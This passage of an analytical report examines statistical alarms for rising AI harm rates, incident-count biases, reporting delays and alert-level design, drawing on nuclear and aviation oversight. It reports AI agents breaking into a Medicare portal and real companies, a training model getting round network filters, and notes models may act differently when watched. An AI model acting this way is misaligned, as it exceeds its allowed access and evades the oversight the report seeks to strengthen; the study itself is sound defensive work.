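The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence on the average risk since launch. The upper bound comes from an ordinary confidence interval on the test data, because the developer calculates it only once. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of being wrong.

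Suppose the firm found errors in 10 per cent of 1,000 answers before launch and tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The upper bound on the pre-launch error rate is about 11.9 per cent (with a 2.5 per cent chance of error), so the alarm sounds only if the lower bound on the deployed rate passes 16.9 per cent. If the true rates are 10 per cent before launch and 16 per cent after, the system is over its limit, but the alarm will very probably never sound. Checking more answers after launch won't fix this, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty left by the small pre-launch test. If the firm had tested 10,000 answers before launch, the threshold would have been about 15.6 per cent.

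Averaging the error rate since launch also dilutes a recent increase. If the rate is 10 per cent for the first 10,000 answers and then jumps to 25 per cent, it takes about 8,500 more answers for the average itself to pass 16.9 per cent. Timans and colleagues test the current risk at each step instead of the average, but a long good record also slows their betting-based test, and its worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

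### When nobody knows which answers were wrong

These methods need labels for whether each output was right, and they can't react faster than the labels arrive. Schirmer and colleagues try to do without labels. They study test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adapting to new data while in use. Adaptation can help a model cope with unfamiliar data, but it can also make the model collapse until it gives the same answer to every input, often without any outward sign.

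One method uses the model's own uncertainty as a proxy for labels. It uses 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment to set an uncertainty cutoff that separates likely errors from likely correct answers, and to measure how often the model was uncertain but correct. In deployment, it subtracts that rate from the share of cases in which the model is uncertain. If the model was uncertain but correct in 6 per cent of the labelled cases and is now uncertain in 30 per cent of cases, the inferred error rate is at least about 24 per cent, before allowing for chance.

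The inference assumes that the share of uncertain but correct answers rises in deployment by no more than the share of errors that the model makes confidently. If new users ask harder questions and the model becomes less certain but still answers correctly, the assumption can fail and the alarm can be false. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption without labels.

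They tested the alarm on image benchmarks with a tolerance of five percentage points and a permitted false alarm probability of 20 per cent. It stayed silent on ordinary pictures and on satellite images where errors increased but remained within tolerance. It sounded in fewer than 25 steps on pictures with severe added noise for all four adaptation methods in the main comparison. It also detected a collapse they induced by making a model adapt too fast. A simpler alarm that treated the uncertainty as the error rate missed the violation in all but one of the cases they illustrate.

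For methods that adapt only a model's last layer, however, uncertainty was a poor proxy and the alarm failed even under severe noise. A proxy based on a picture's distance from the typical member of its class gave a tighter bound. The assumption also failed throughout one test, on a model that did not adapt. So a developer would have to validate a proxy for each kind of system before relying on it, which would require some labels.

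### Choosing which cases to check

Between checking everything and checking nothing, a developer can pay for a limited number of labels. Cao asks how best to spend them. Suppose the developer can afford to label a fraction *f* of cases while the system is safe, and chooses them using only the labels it already has. In the worst case, to a first approximation, the delay is at least

ln(*A*) / *I* + 1/*f*

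where *A* is the alarm level and *I* is the information in each label, the same quantity that determined the delay of the CUSUM. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even when every case is labelled. The second is the wait for the next label. A developer that labels every hundredth case can have an increase begin just after a label, and then it learns nothing for 99 cases.

The developer can shorten the wait by watching the inputs, which it can do without labels. Under Cao's rule, the developer gets a label for every case once the inputs look different from before, but raises an alarm only if the labels show too many errors, because a change in the inputs may be harmless. Cao tested an income-prediction model trained on Californian census data. The inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1 to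 14.9 per cent in DC and rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota.

Cao replayed these data, and data from a second task on travel times, in random order. When only 0.2 to 1 per cent of cases could be labelled, the best rule that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful shifts as one that used them. The gap was largest when labels were scarcest.

A rule that watches the inputs can miss an increase in errors if the inputs stay the same. When Cao made errors more common without changing the inputs, the rule missed the increase in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases each on the travel-time task with the smallest budget. A rule that used only past labels missed it in two runs, and a hybrid of the two rules missed it in 49. Even the rule that used only past labels took about 42,500 cases on average to detect the increase, against a theoretical minimum of about 3,000, and Cao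 leaves open whether any rule can get close to that minimum. Watching the inputs can also lead to unnecessary labelling. After the harmless shift to DC, the rule ordered labels for more than 99 per cent of cases, because its budget applied only while the inputs looked normal.

The theory is recent, and Cao discloses using language models to develop the proofs, so it would be sensible to wait for others to check them. The basic recommendation is plausible without the theorem. A firm can use easily collected signals to decide where to look, keep some random checks for problems those signals miss, and let only verified errors raise the alarm. But if reviewers pick the most suspicious sessions, they will find errors at a higher rate than in sessions overall, and the bet will no longer be fair. Under Cao's rule, the firm avoids this by deciding whether to label the next case before seeing its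 input.

### Where the guarantees end

Timans, Schirmer and Cao tested their methods on replayed benchmark data or simulated streams. None monitored a language model or a system in live use. Their results show that the mathematics works when its conditions hold, but a developer has to establish that those conditions hold for its own product.

Labels from another model are a weak point. Few developers could have people read 20 million sessions a quarter, so the firm might use a second AI system to look for severe incidents. If that grader wrongly flags one session in a million, it produces 20 false reports a quarter, compared with eight real incidents that reach users. If its error rate rises to 1.4 in a million, it produces eight more false reports, as many as a doubling of real incidents would add. The e-process would detect the increase in flags, but people would have to check the flagged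 sessions to learn whether real incidents had increased, which is feasible at 20 or 30 a quarter. They would also have to check some unflagged sessions, although severe incidents that the grader misses are too rare to find in a small random sample.

Dependence between runs can also undermine a guarantee. The alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes that runs are independent. Timans and colleagues drop that assumption, but they require the risk of each run, given all earlier runs, to stay within the limit. In AISI's security tests, one agent left behind accounts that later agents used. After such an event, the risk in the next run may be well above the limit even if the average over all runs is below it. If the board had set its limit on the average, an alarm would then be false by the board's definition but correct by that of Timans and colleagues. The firm has to decide whether its limit applies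 to each run given the earlier ones or to the average over all runs.

A new model version doesn't invalidate the bet, since the firm can apply the same limit to whichever version is running. But the old version's good record delays the detection of a bad new one. Restarting the bet with every release removes the delay but adds a new 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With four releases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach almost 20 per cent. Each version would also run for only a quarter, so the bet would have to reach 20 on a single count, which would need to be 11 or more. If the new version had doubled the rate, the count would be that high only 18 per cent of the time.

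None of these methods can correct for a system that behaves differently when observed. If a model can distinguish test sessions from real ones, a confidence sequence calculated from the tests describes only its behaviour in tests. The firm can reduce this problem by reviewing real sessions chosen at random after they end, so that nothing in a session reveals whether anyone will review it. These reviews would still miss harm that leaves no trace in the logs.

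Even when every condition holds, Ville's inequality limits only the chance of a false alarm. Timans and colleagues prove that their alarm will eventually sound if the risk goes over the limit and stays there, but the proof doesn't limit how long that takes. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. For those cases they suggest controlling the average time between false alarms (the average run length) instead of the chance of any false alarm over the system's lifetime. A firm that worries more about missed dangers should probably do that. Before launch, it should also simulate the alarm at several rates above the limit, with the increase starting after one quiet quarter and after eight, and publish the detection times alongside the false alarm rate.

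## What incident counts measure, and how late they arrive

The firm's detection times assume that incidents reach the analyst as soon as they happen, and its tolerated rate assumes that the firm always records half of them. If either assumption fails, the firm can get a false alarm or miss a real change in the system.

### Three ways to double a count

A recorded count is the product of three factors:

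recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × probability of recording

The firm has 20 million sessions a quarter, four severe incidents per 10 million sessions, and a 50 per cent chance of recording each incident, so it records four incidents a quarter on average. The table shows what happens to the trigger of nine when these factors change.

| What changes | Sessions | Incidents per 10 million sessions | Share recorded | Expected count | Chance of nine or more |
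|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 million | 4 | 50% | 4 | 2% |
| Use doubles | 40 million | 4 | 50% | 8 | 41% |
| The system becomes twice as dangerous | 20 million | 8 | 50% | 8 | 41% |
| The firm starts to find every incident | 20 million | 4 | 100% | 8 | 41% |
| All three factors rise by 26% | 25.2 million | 5.04 | 63% | 8 | 41% |
| Danger doubles and recording halves | 20 million | 8 | 25% | 4 | 2% |

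Heavier use, a more dangerous system and better record-keeping all affect the test in the same way. In the last row, twice as many incidents reach users, but the trigger is no more likely to fire.

The board's limit applies to the yearly total, so an alarm caused by heavier use is correct even though each session is as safe as before. An alarm caused by better recording is false, because better recording raises the count without raising the actual total.

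Exposure is the easiest factor to correct for, if someone publishes it. In September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a small percentage of bad runs produces a large count. Anthropic has published one figure with a denominator. It searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models had internet access and found three in which the models broke into real companies, or about two per 100,000 runs. The two figures cover very different kinds of incident, and only Anthropic's could be used in a rate test.

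The probability that an incident is recorded is harder to estimate. The firm could ask a second team to search the same logs independently, then check how many of the incidents that team found were already on record. If the team found ten severe incidents and the firm had recorded five of them, the best estimate would be 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 81 per cent. The tolerated count of four could then be anything from 1.5 to 6.5.

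### Driverless cars in the press and in official records

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report their mileage every year. This gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to check a press-based count against a mandatory one. They compared the driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database, 75 in all, with the official collision reports, of which there were 793. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, although the dates span only 74.)

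The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late press coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting the press series by two months raised it only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction gave a significant result.

A low correlation would be likely even if the press covered collisions without bias. Suppose collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and journalists report a random tenth of them. Their count would average about one a month and vary mostly by chance, so its correlation with the full record would be about 0.5. The actual correlation is far lower, partly because the database also includes near misses and incidents outside California.

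Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic, using the level and recent trend of incidents. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sources achieve, was

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Much of the disagreement was unavoidable. The press series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the official series. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is slightly better than kappa indicates, but still far too weak to base a trigger on.

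A search for dates when the average level changed gave similar results. It found five such dates in the official record and three in the press series, and only two matched (February 2021 and November 2024). One of the dates found only in the official record was in August 2023, around the time Cruise's driverless service ran into trouble. That October a Cruise taxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Its official collision count fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press series, the average for the next six months was 0.37 standard deviations higher than for the six months before, because journalists were writing about Cruise. The rise was not statistically significant, but a regulator who judged the suspension by press reports would have seen no sign that collisions had fallen.

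Dividing the incident count by mileage was of limited help. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count stayed flat while the rate drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the mileage covers only California, while the count includes incidents from elsewhere.

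### Deepfakes, which have no official record

Abraham and colleagues had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and nothing to check them against. They adjusted the counts for the popularity of deepfake software, measured by GitHub stars, and for public attention, measured by Google searches. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 per cent more recorded incidents. The p-value was 0.12, so this is only suggestive evidence that attention affects what editors record.

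Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series rose earlier, in March 2022, and then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm moved permanently to a higher level. The result held when they changed several settings, including how quickly old GitHub stars lose their weight.

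The evidence that the higher level has lasted is weaker. When the researchers let their method divide the series into five periods instead of three, the clear rise began in January 2023, and by the last eight months the adjusted level was almost back to the long-run mean. Those eight months averaged 13.2 incidents a month, the highest count in the series, but the adjusted level fell because the number of stars, which is the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk declined or the stars just grew faster than the incidents.

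### Whether experts do better

In their summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Abraham and colleagues argue that experts are preferable to count-based triggers because expert reading of the driverless-car data "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

The experts did this reading themselves, using only the database entries. They excluded Teslas, because a human supervises them, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They arrived at three dates: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They match two of these to important breaks in the official record, apparently those of December 2021 and August 2023. If so, the June 2022 date is six months late and the October 2023 date is two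 months late.

This is thin evidence that experts do better. The readers already knew what had happened to Cruise, and nobody tested how many false turning points an expert would pick out of the same entries. The assumption that cars seldom become more dangerous also excludes the change a trigger has to detect. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning detects changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. A proper test would give several experts only the entries available on a series of past dates, ask them each time whether to escalate, and score their answers against the official record.

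Experts are more reliable when they explain an alarm. Anyone who read the Cruise articles would have known that the cars were off the road, which no count of articles could show. So it makes sense for a written rule to determine when experts must look, and for the experts to work out which of the three factors has changed. If experts also decide when to look, the firm loses the main benefit of a trigger, which is that nobody can put off the question.

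### Comparing groups within one system

The test that Dai and colleagues use to find over-represented groups works without knowing what share of harmed people complain. If everybody became twice as likely to complain, each group's share of the complaints would stay the same. For each group,

share of complaints / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of complaints per harmed person in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. If a group's share of complaints is at least β times its share of users, and the analyst assumes that its relative reporting is at most *b*, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*. For example, if a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of users and it over-reports by at most 25 per cent, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4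 times the average. The analyst can't confirm *b* from the complaints, so must justify it another way.

One version of the test uses bets, as Timans and colleagues do for errors. For each group, a gambler bets that the group's share of complaints is more than β times its share of users. With 29 groups and a permitted false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the test flags a group when its stake reaches 290 times its starting value, instead of the 10 times needed if there were only one group. This Bonferroni correction delays the alarm only slightly because a winning stake grows exponentially.

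Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The analysts knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis, although published case studies had begun to point to it in early 2021.

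The second example used mortgage applications from 2019. An earlier investigation had found that American lenders rejected applicants of some races more often even when their debts were healthy relative to their income. No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them from 183,000 rejected applications at three large lenders, under three assumptions about who complains. They searched 115 groups for those in which lenders rejected financially healthy applicants at least 20 per cent more often than average. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the complaints.

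| Who complains | Most any group over-reports | First alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | First alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly healthy applicants | 1.4 times | 638 complaints | 1.70 | 16,425 complaints | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 2.3 times | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly struggling applicants | 2.7 times | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

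The test found groups with a clearly higher risk even when most complaints came from applicants with weak finances, though the mathematics did not guarantee this. If every rejected applicant complains, β would have to be 1.2 × 2.3, or about 2.8, to guarantee a relative risk of 1.2, and Dai and colleagues tried nothing above 1.8. A faster test using a large-sample approximation did worse. With β at 1.6 and most complaints coming from applicants with weak finances, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5 per cent above the norm.

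The comparison also can't replace a rate trigger. If the firm's system became twice as dangerous for everyone, each group's share of complaints would stay the same and the test would not trigger. It is most useful alongside a test of the total, to catch harm to a group too small to noticeably change that total.

### Where the time goes

Even a count that measures the right thing can arrive too late to help. After an event, someone has to discover it, report it to whoever keeps the count, test the count, decide what to do, and act. The test adds further delay because it usually needs several events to reach significance.

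In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, asked to research public spending on medicines, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages presented to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses the American date for the break-in, which happened early on 19 June in Australia.

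| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI has documented the break-in | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |

News reports gave OpenAI's delay as 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* makes clear that this runs from the break-in to the email, which OpenAI sent about a month after discovering the break-in. A rule that required developers to report within a day of discovery would have shortened only the time after discovery, by about four weeks. The portal would still have been open to the same attack for the eight weeks before OpenAI knew of it.

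OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review earlier training and testing, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

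A second OpenAI incident had almost the opposite pattern. On 20 September a model in training got round its network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic mechanism for stopping the run then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A working stop mechanism could have prevented almost nine-tenths of the total delay, while a perfect detector would have shortened it by at most 15 minutes.

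Counts based on press reports arrive even later. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and a report of it. The distribution they fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, but almost a fifth of reports in it come more than six months after the incident. Some of these are probably later articles about incidents already in the database, so the delay before an incident first appears may be shorter. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days.

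The testing schedule also adds a delay. If the firm tests at the end of each quarter, a report that arrives at a random moment waits about six weeks on average for the next test. Cutting the reporting delay to a few days gains the firm little unless it also tests more often.

### Nowcasting

Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing dates the Medicare break-in to 18 June, but the public learned of it only in late September. Anyone who counted June's incidents in July or August would have missed it. More incidents may come to light, because OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times.

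Nowcasting estimates how many events have happened from the number reported so far. The analyst uses older incidents to measure what share of reports arrives within one month, two months and so on. If 60 per cent usually arrive by the time of the test, the analyst divides the current count by 0.6 to estimate the final count. Abraham and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the last four months of their deepfake data and multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five.

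An estimate of this kind is useful in a chart, but a test that treats it as an observed count can give misleading results. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the firm's incidents have been reported so far. At the tolerated rate, the firm would expect 0.8 reports. Two reports would scale up to ten incidents, which is past the trigger of nine, but two or more reports will arrive 19 per cent of the time even when nothing is wrong. The firm should instead leave the count unadjusted and scale down the tolerated rate.

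| Share of reports that has arrived | Tolerated count so far | Correct trigger | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting a doubling | False alarm rate if the firm scales up the count and keeps nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 6 | 3.6% | 35% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3 | 4.7% | 22% | 19% |

When only 60 per cent of reports have arrived, the firm loses little power if it lowers the trigger from nine to six, partly because the false-alarm rate is then closer to the permitted 5 per cent. If it ignored the delay and kept the trigger at nine, its chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate would fall to about 6 per cent.

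All of this assumes that the delay pattern stays the same. If the firm improves its logging so that 90 per cent of reports arrive by the test date, but still divides by 0.6, it will overestimate the number of incidents by half. Abraham and colleagues list delay models that can change over time as future work. Nowcasting from past delays also can't predict a discovery like OpenAI's in August, when one review of old records uncovered several incidents at once.

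### How early a trigger has to fire

If the true rate is rising, it will keep rising between the moment it reaches the trigger level and the moment someone acts. A firm that wants to act before the rate passes its limit therefore has to set the trigger lower. Suppose that the rate doubles every *D* months and that the total delay is *L* months. A rate of *x* at the start of the delay will have grown to *x* · 2^(*L*/*D*) by the end. Setting this equal to the limit gives

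trigger level = limit × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

If the true incident rate doubles every four months and the total delay is two months, the trigger level is 2^(−0.5), or 71 per cent, of the limit. For a limit of four incidents a quarter, that is a true rate of 2.8 a quarter. The next table gives the trigger level for other delays.

| Total delay | Rate doubles every 4 months | Rate doubles every 12 months |
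|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 89% |
| 89 days, as from the Medicare break-in to the shutdown | 60% | 84% |
| 170 days, the mean for press reports on driverless cars | 38% | 72% |
| 8 months | 25% | 63% |

The doubling time can be short even if the system is not getting worse. If the limit applies to total harm and use doubles every four months, the expected number of incidents doubles every four months too. The firm can forecast this part of the growth from its usage records, without waiting for incidents.

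The 71 per cent applies to the true rate, which the firm can't observe. If it tests a quarter's count against 2.8 instead of four, the count needed to trigger escalation falls from nine to seven, but a count that high occurs in only 11 per cent of quarters when the true rate has reached four. The total delay therefore has to include the time the test takes to trigger. If that is about six months, the total rises from two months to eight, and the trigger level falls to 25 per cent of the limit, or one incident a quarter.

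A trigger that low would fire for many systems that never come near the limit. If the true rate settles at three incidents a quarter, the system is within tolerance and every alarm is false. An early trigger is therefore better for starting a review than for restricting the system. Shortening the delay avoids this trade-off. Cutting the total delay from eight months to four would double the trigger level, from 25 to 50 per cent of the limit.

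## Alert levels, and verdicts that flip between them

The firm's trigger starts an investigation, but many safety regimes also keep a standing alert level, which determines what restrictions apply until the next review. When counts are small, the alert level can rise and fall repeatedly while the true rate stays the same.

Suppose the firm declares an alert after any quarter with five or more incidents, which is whenever its best estimate is above the tolerated four. If the true rate is exactly four, 37 per cent of quarters qualify. The status changes between successive quarters if one qualifies and the other doesn't. If *p* is the chance that a quarter qualifies,

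chance of a change = 2 · *p* · (1 − *p*) = 2 · 0.371 · 0.629 = 47%

The firm would switch the alert on or off almost every other quarter, although nothing about the system had changed.

A significance test does not prevent this flipping. With the trigger at nine, the status changes from one quarter to the next only 4 per cent of the time if the true rate is four. But if the true rate is eight, 41 per cent of quarters reach the trigger and the status changes 48 per cent of the time. The chance of a change peaks at 50 per cent when a quarter is equally likely to reach the trigger or not, which for a trigger of nine happens at a true rate of about 8.7. With the test, flipping is therefore worst near the doubled rate that the firm fears, instead of at the tolerated rate. A regulator who watched the alert come and go might think that the firm kept fixing the problem and losing control again, when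 the rate had been too high throughout.

### Significant and non-significant quarters

It is easy to read the end of an alert as a recovery. The statistician Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, explains the mistake with two experiments. One gives an estimated effect of 25 and the other an estimated effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 10. The first result is significant, with a p-value of 1.2 per cent, and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, and its standard error is

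√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

The difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily explain it.

Gelman and Hal Stern developed the argument in a 2006 paper. Two runs of the same experiment can easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers would take for a failure and a clear success. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) stresses that their argument goes beyond the arbitrariness of any cutoff.

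Nine incidents in one quarter are significant for the firm, and four in the next are not. But the difference between the two counts has a p-value of 13 per cent, the same as when the firm compared nine incidents with a baseline of four. The firm would need a quarter with two or fewer incidents to show a significant fall from nine at the 5 per cent level, whereas the simple rule ends the alert at eight or fewer.

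McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, argue for dropping significance thresholds in both research and decisions. The firm will still need a cutoff for any all-or-nothing response, such as suspending a product, but it can use different cutoffs to start and end an alert.

### Ways to steady an alert

The table compares the simple rule with four remedies. A false alert is one that starts while the true rate is four. The delays are for a true rate that doubles from four to eight.

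| Rule for the alert | Status changes between quarters if the true rate is 8 | Share of quarters on alert at that rate | Average quarters to the first alert after a doubling | Average length of a false alert, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in the latest quarter | 48% | 41% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 24 or more in the last four quarters | 7% | 94% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Nine or more in each of the last two quarters | 20% | 17% | 8.5 | 1.0 |
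| Starts at nine, lasts at least four quarters, then ends at the first count below nine | 28% | 66% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Starts at nine, ends after two successive quarters at four or fewer | 2% | 98% | 2.5 | 4.1 |

A longer window smooths the count because successive totals share three of their four quarters. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* describes similar smoothing over a shorter window, with restrictions tightening when the seven-day average of hospital admissions passes a threshold. The firm's yearly window adds little to the average delay after the rate doubles, but it is slow to react to a sudden jump. If the rate triples, the chance of an alert at the end of the first quarter is 53 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the simple rule. The window also keeps old incidents in the total, so if the rate returns to four after a bad year, there is a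 53 per cent chance that the alert will still be on two quarters later.

Requiring two breaches in a row makes false alerts extremely rare, but it adds six quarters to the average delay. The status also changes less often, but mainly because the alert is off in 83 per cent of quarters, when it should be on in all of them, so a low rate of flipping is not enough to recommend a rule. Lowering the trigger to seven in each of two successive quarters cuts the delay to 3.6 quarters, with an average run length of 91. The firm's CUSUM does better on both measures because it also uses how far each count is above or below its reference value.

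A minimum time at a level guarantees that staff can finish an investigation before the status changes, without delaying the start of an alert. Once the minimum has passed, however, the alert ends as easily as before. At a true rate of eight, the firm would still be off alert a third of the time.

The last rule in the table is an example of hysteresis, which makes it harder to leave an alert level than to enter it. At a true rate of eight, a quarter has four or fewer incidents 10 per cent of the time. A given pair of quarters therefore ends the alert wrongly with a probability of

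0.0996 · 0.0996 = 1%

and the alert would last about 28 years on average if nobody fixed the problem. The delay comes at the other end. A false alert lasts a year instead of a quarter, so at a true rate of four the firm spends 8 per cent of its time on alert instead of 2. That is a small price if the alert means extra log reviews and a large one if it means that customers lose the product.

Epidemic planners have used the same idea. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulates a policy in which restrictions start when the case rate rises above one threshold, last for a minimum number of days and end only when the rate falls below a lower threshold. *Social distancing and mask-wearing could avoid recurrent stay-at-home restrictions* models New York City with stay-at-home orders that resume at two hospital admissions a day per 100,000 residents and end at 0.8. *When should lockdown be implemented?*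 justifies this approach on the grounds that policymakers are likely to relax measures only when they have substantial evidence that the epidemic is under control.

Starting the alert requires evidence of danger, and ending it requires evidence of safety. A strict version of this rule would end the alert only after a year with nine incidents or fewer, which a system exactly at the limit would achieve only 4 per cent of the time. The firm's two quiet quarters are much weaker evidence of safety, since the same system would produce two such quarters 40 per cent of the time.

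### The colours of nuclear oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) designed one of the best-documented systems of alert levels at the end of the 1990s and still uses it. The agency wanted to replace a process that, according to NRC (1999), was frequently subjective and led to action that was at times "neither scrutable nor predictable". Under the new system, plant operators report a set of performance indicators every quarter, and each indicator gets a colour.

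NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose the limits. The clearest example is the indicator for unplanned scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns. It counts scrams over the previous four quarters and scales the total to 7,000 hours of operation, or one year at 80 per cent of capacity.

| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | What the limit is based on | What follows |
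|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | The normal range for the industry | The operator corrects problems itself, under routine inspection |
| White | More than 3 | Outside the normal range, but adding no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the frequency of core damage | NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Adding between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year | NRC takes specific action |
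| Red | More than 25 | Adding more than 1 in 10,000 a year | NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable |

NRC set the limit between green and white by taking the highest value that each plant had recorded and choosing a round number that left about 95 per cent of plants in the green band. It rejected adding two standard deviations to the mean, because a few very bad plants would have raised the limit for everyone. For the two higher limits, analysts used risk models of individual plants and raised the scram rate until the frequency of core damage increased by the stated amount. Only these two limits resemble the firm's tolerated rate of four, which an analyst derived from a limit on harm.

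NRC's advisers disagreed about the comparison with other plants. NRC's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* records that some members of its safety committee thought the limits were too high to give early warning, since most indicators would always be green and operators would have less reason to improve. Others accepted the limits because the industry's overall performance was already acceptable, so they only had to pick out the exceptions. An official who voted on the plan objected to the red limit for scrams, pointing out that NRC's staff considered more than 25 a year "realistically unachievable" (NRC, 1999). A plant would become unacceptable in some other way long before that indicator turned red.

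The four-quarter window limits flipping but doesn't end it. If scrams follow a Poisson distribution and a plant averages three in 7,000 hours, it will be above the green limit 35 per cent of the time, and its colour will change from one quarter to the next about 20 per cent of the time. If the windows were separate years instead of overlapping ones, the colour would change from one year to the next 46 per cent of the time. NRC accepts some of this variation. It did not raise the limit between white and yellow to allow for chance, reasoning that an indicator measures performance and is not in itself a criterion for regulatory action. The combination of colours matters more than any one of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* describes how NRC uses the indicators and the inspectors' findings together to place each reactor in one of five columns of an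 "Action Matrix", which determines the follow-up.

Some indicators use fewer than four colours. For unplanned changes in power, the NRC set the limit for white at six a year, using the industry mean plus one standard deviation. It set no limits for yellow or red because it couldn't link the number of changes directly to risk, and such limits would have suggested more precision than the evidence supports.

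The limit for emergency drills has a weaker statistical basis. NRC estimated from inspection reports that staff had performed 1,359 of 1,410 key tasks correctly, or 96 per cent. It then took the square root of the average success rate as the standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points, subtracted that from 96 and rounded the result up to 90 per cent. NRC concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous. For the 120 or so tasks that a plant performs in the two-year window, the standard formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives only 1.7 percentage points. The 90 per cent limit is therefore between three and four standard deviations below the average instead of less than one, so a plant whose performance had slipped noticeably could stay green. (The limit would be fewer standard deviations below the average if failures clustered in one bad drill.) NRC also considered a separate six-month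 limit for drills, which would have reacted faster, but dropped it partly because there was too little data to support such a fine distinction.

### Aviation's three lines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, describes how to set alert levels from a few years of records. Its *Alert levels calculation* places three levels at one, two and three standard deviations above an indicator's average over the preceding period. In the worked example, the accident rates in four successive years are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the fifth year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

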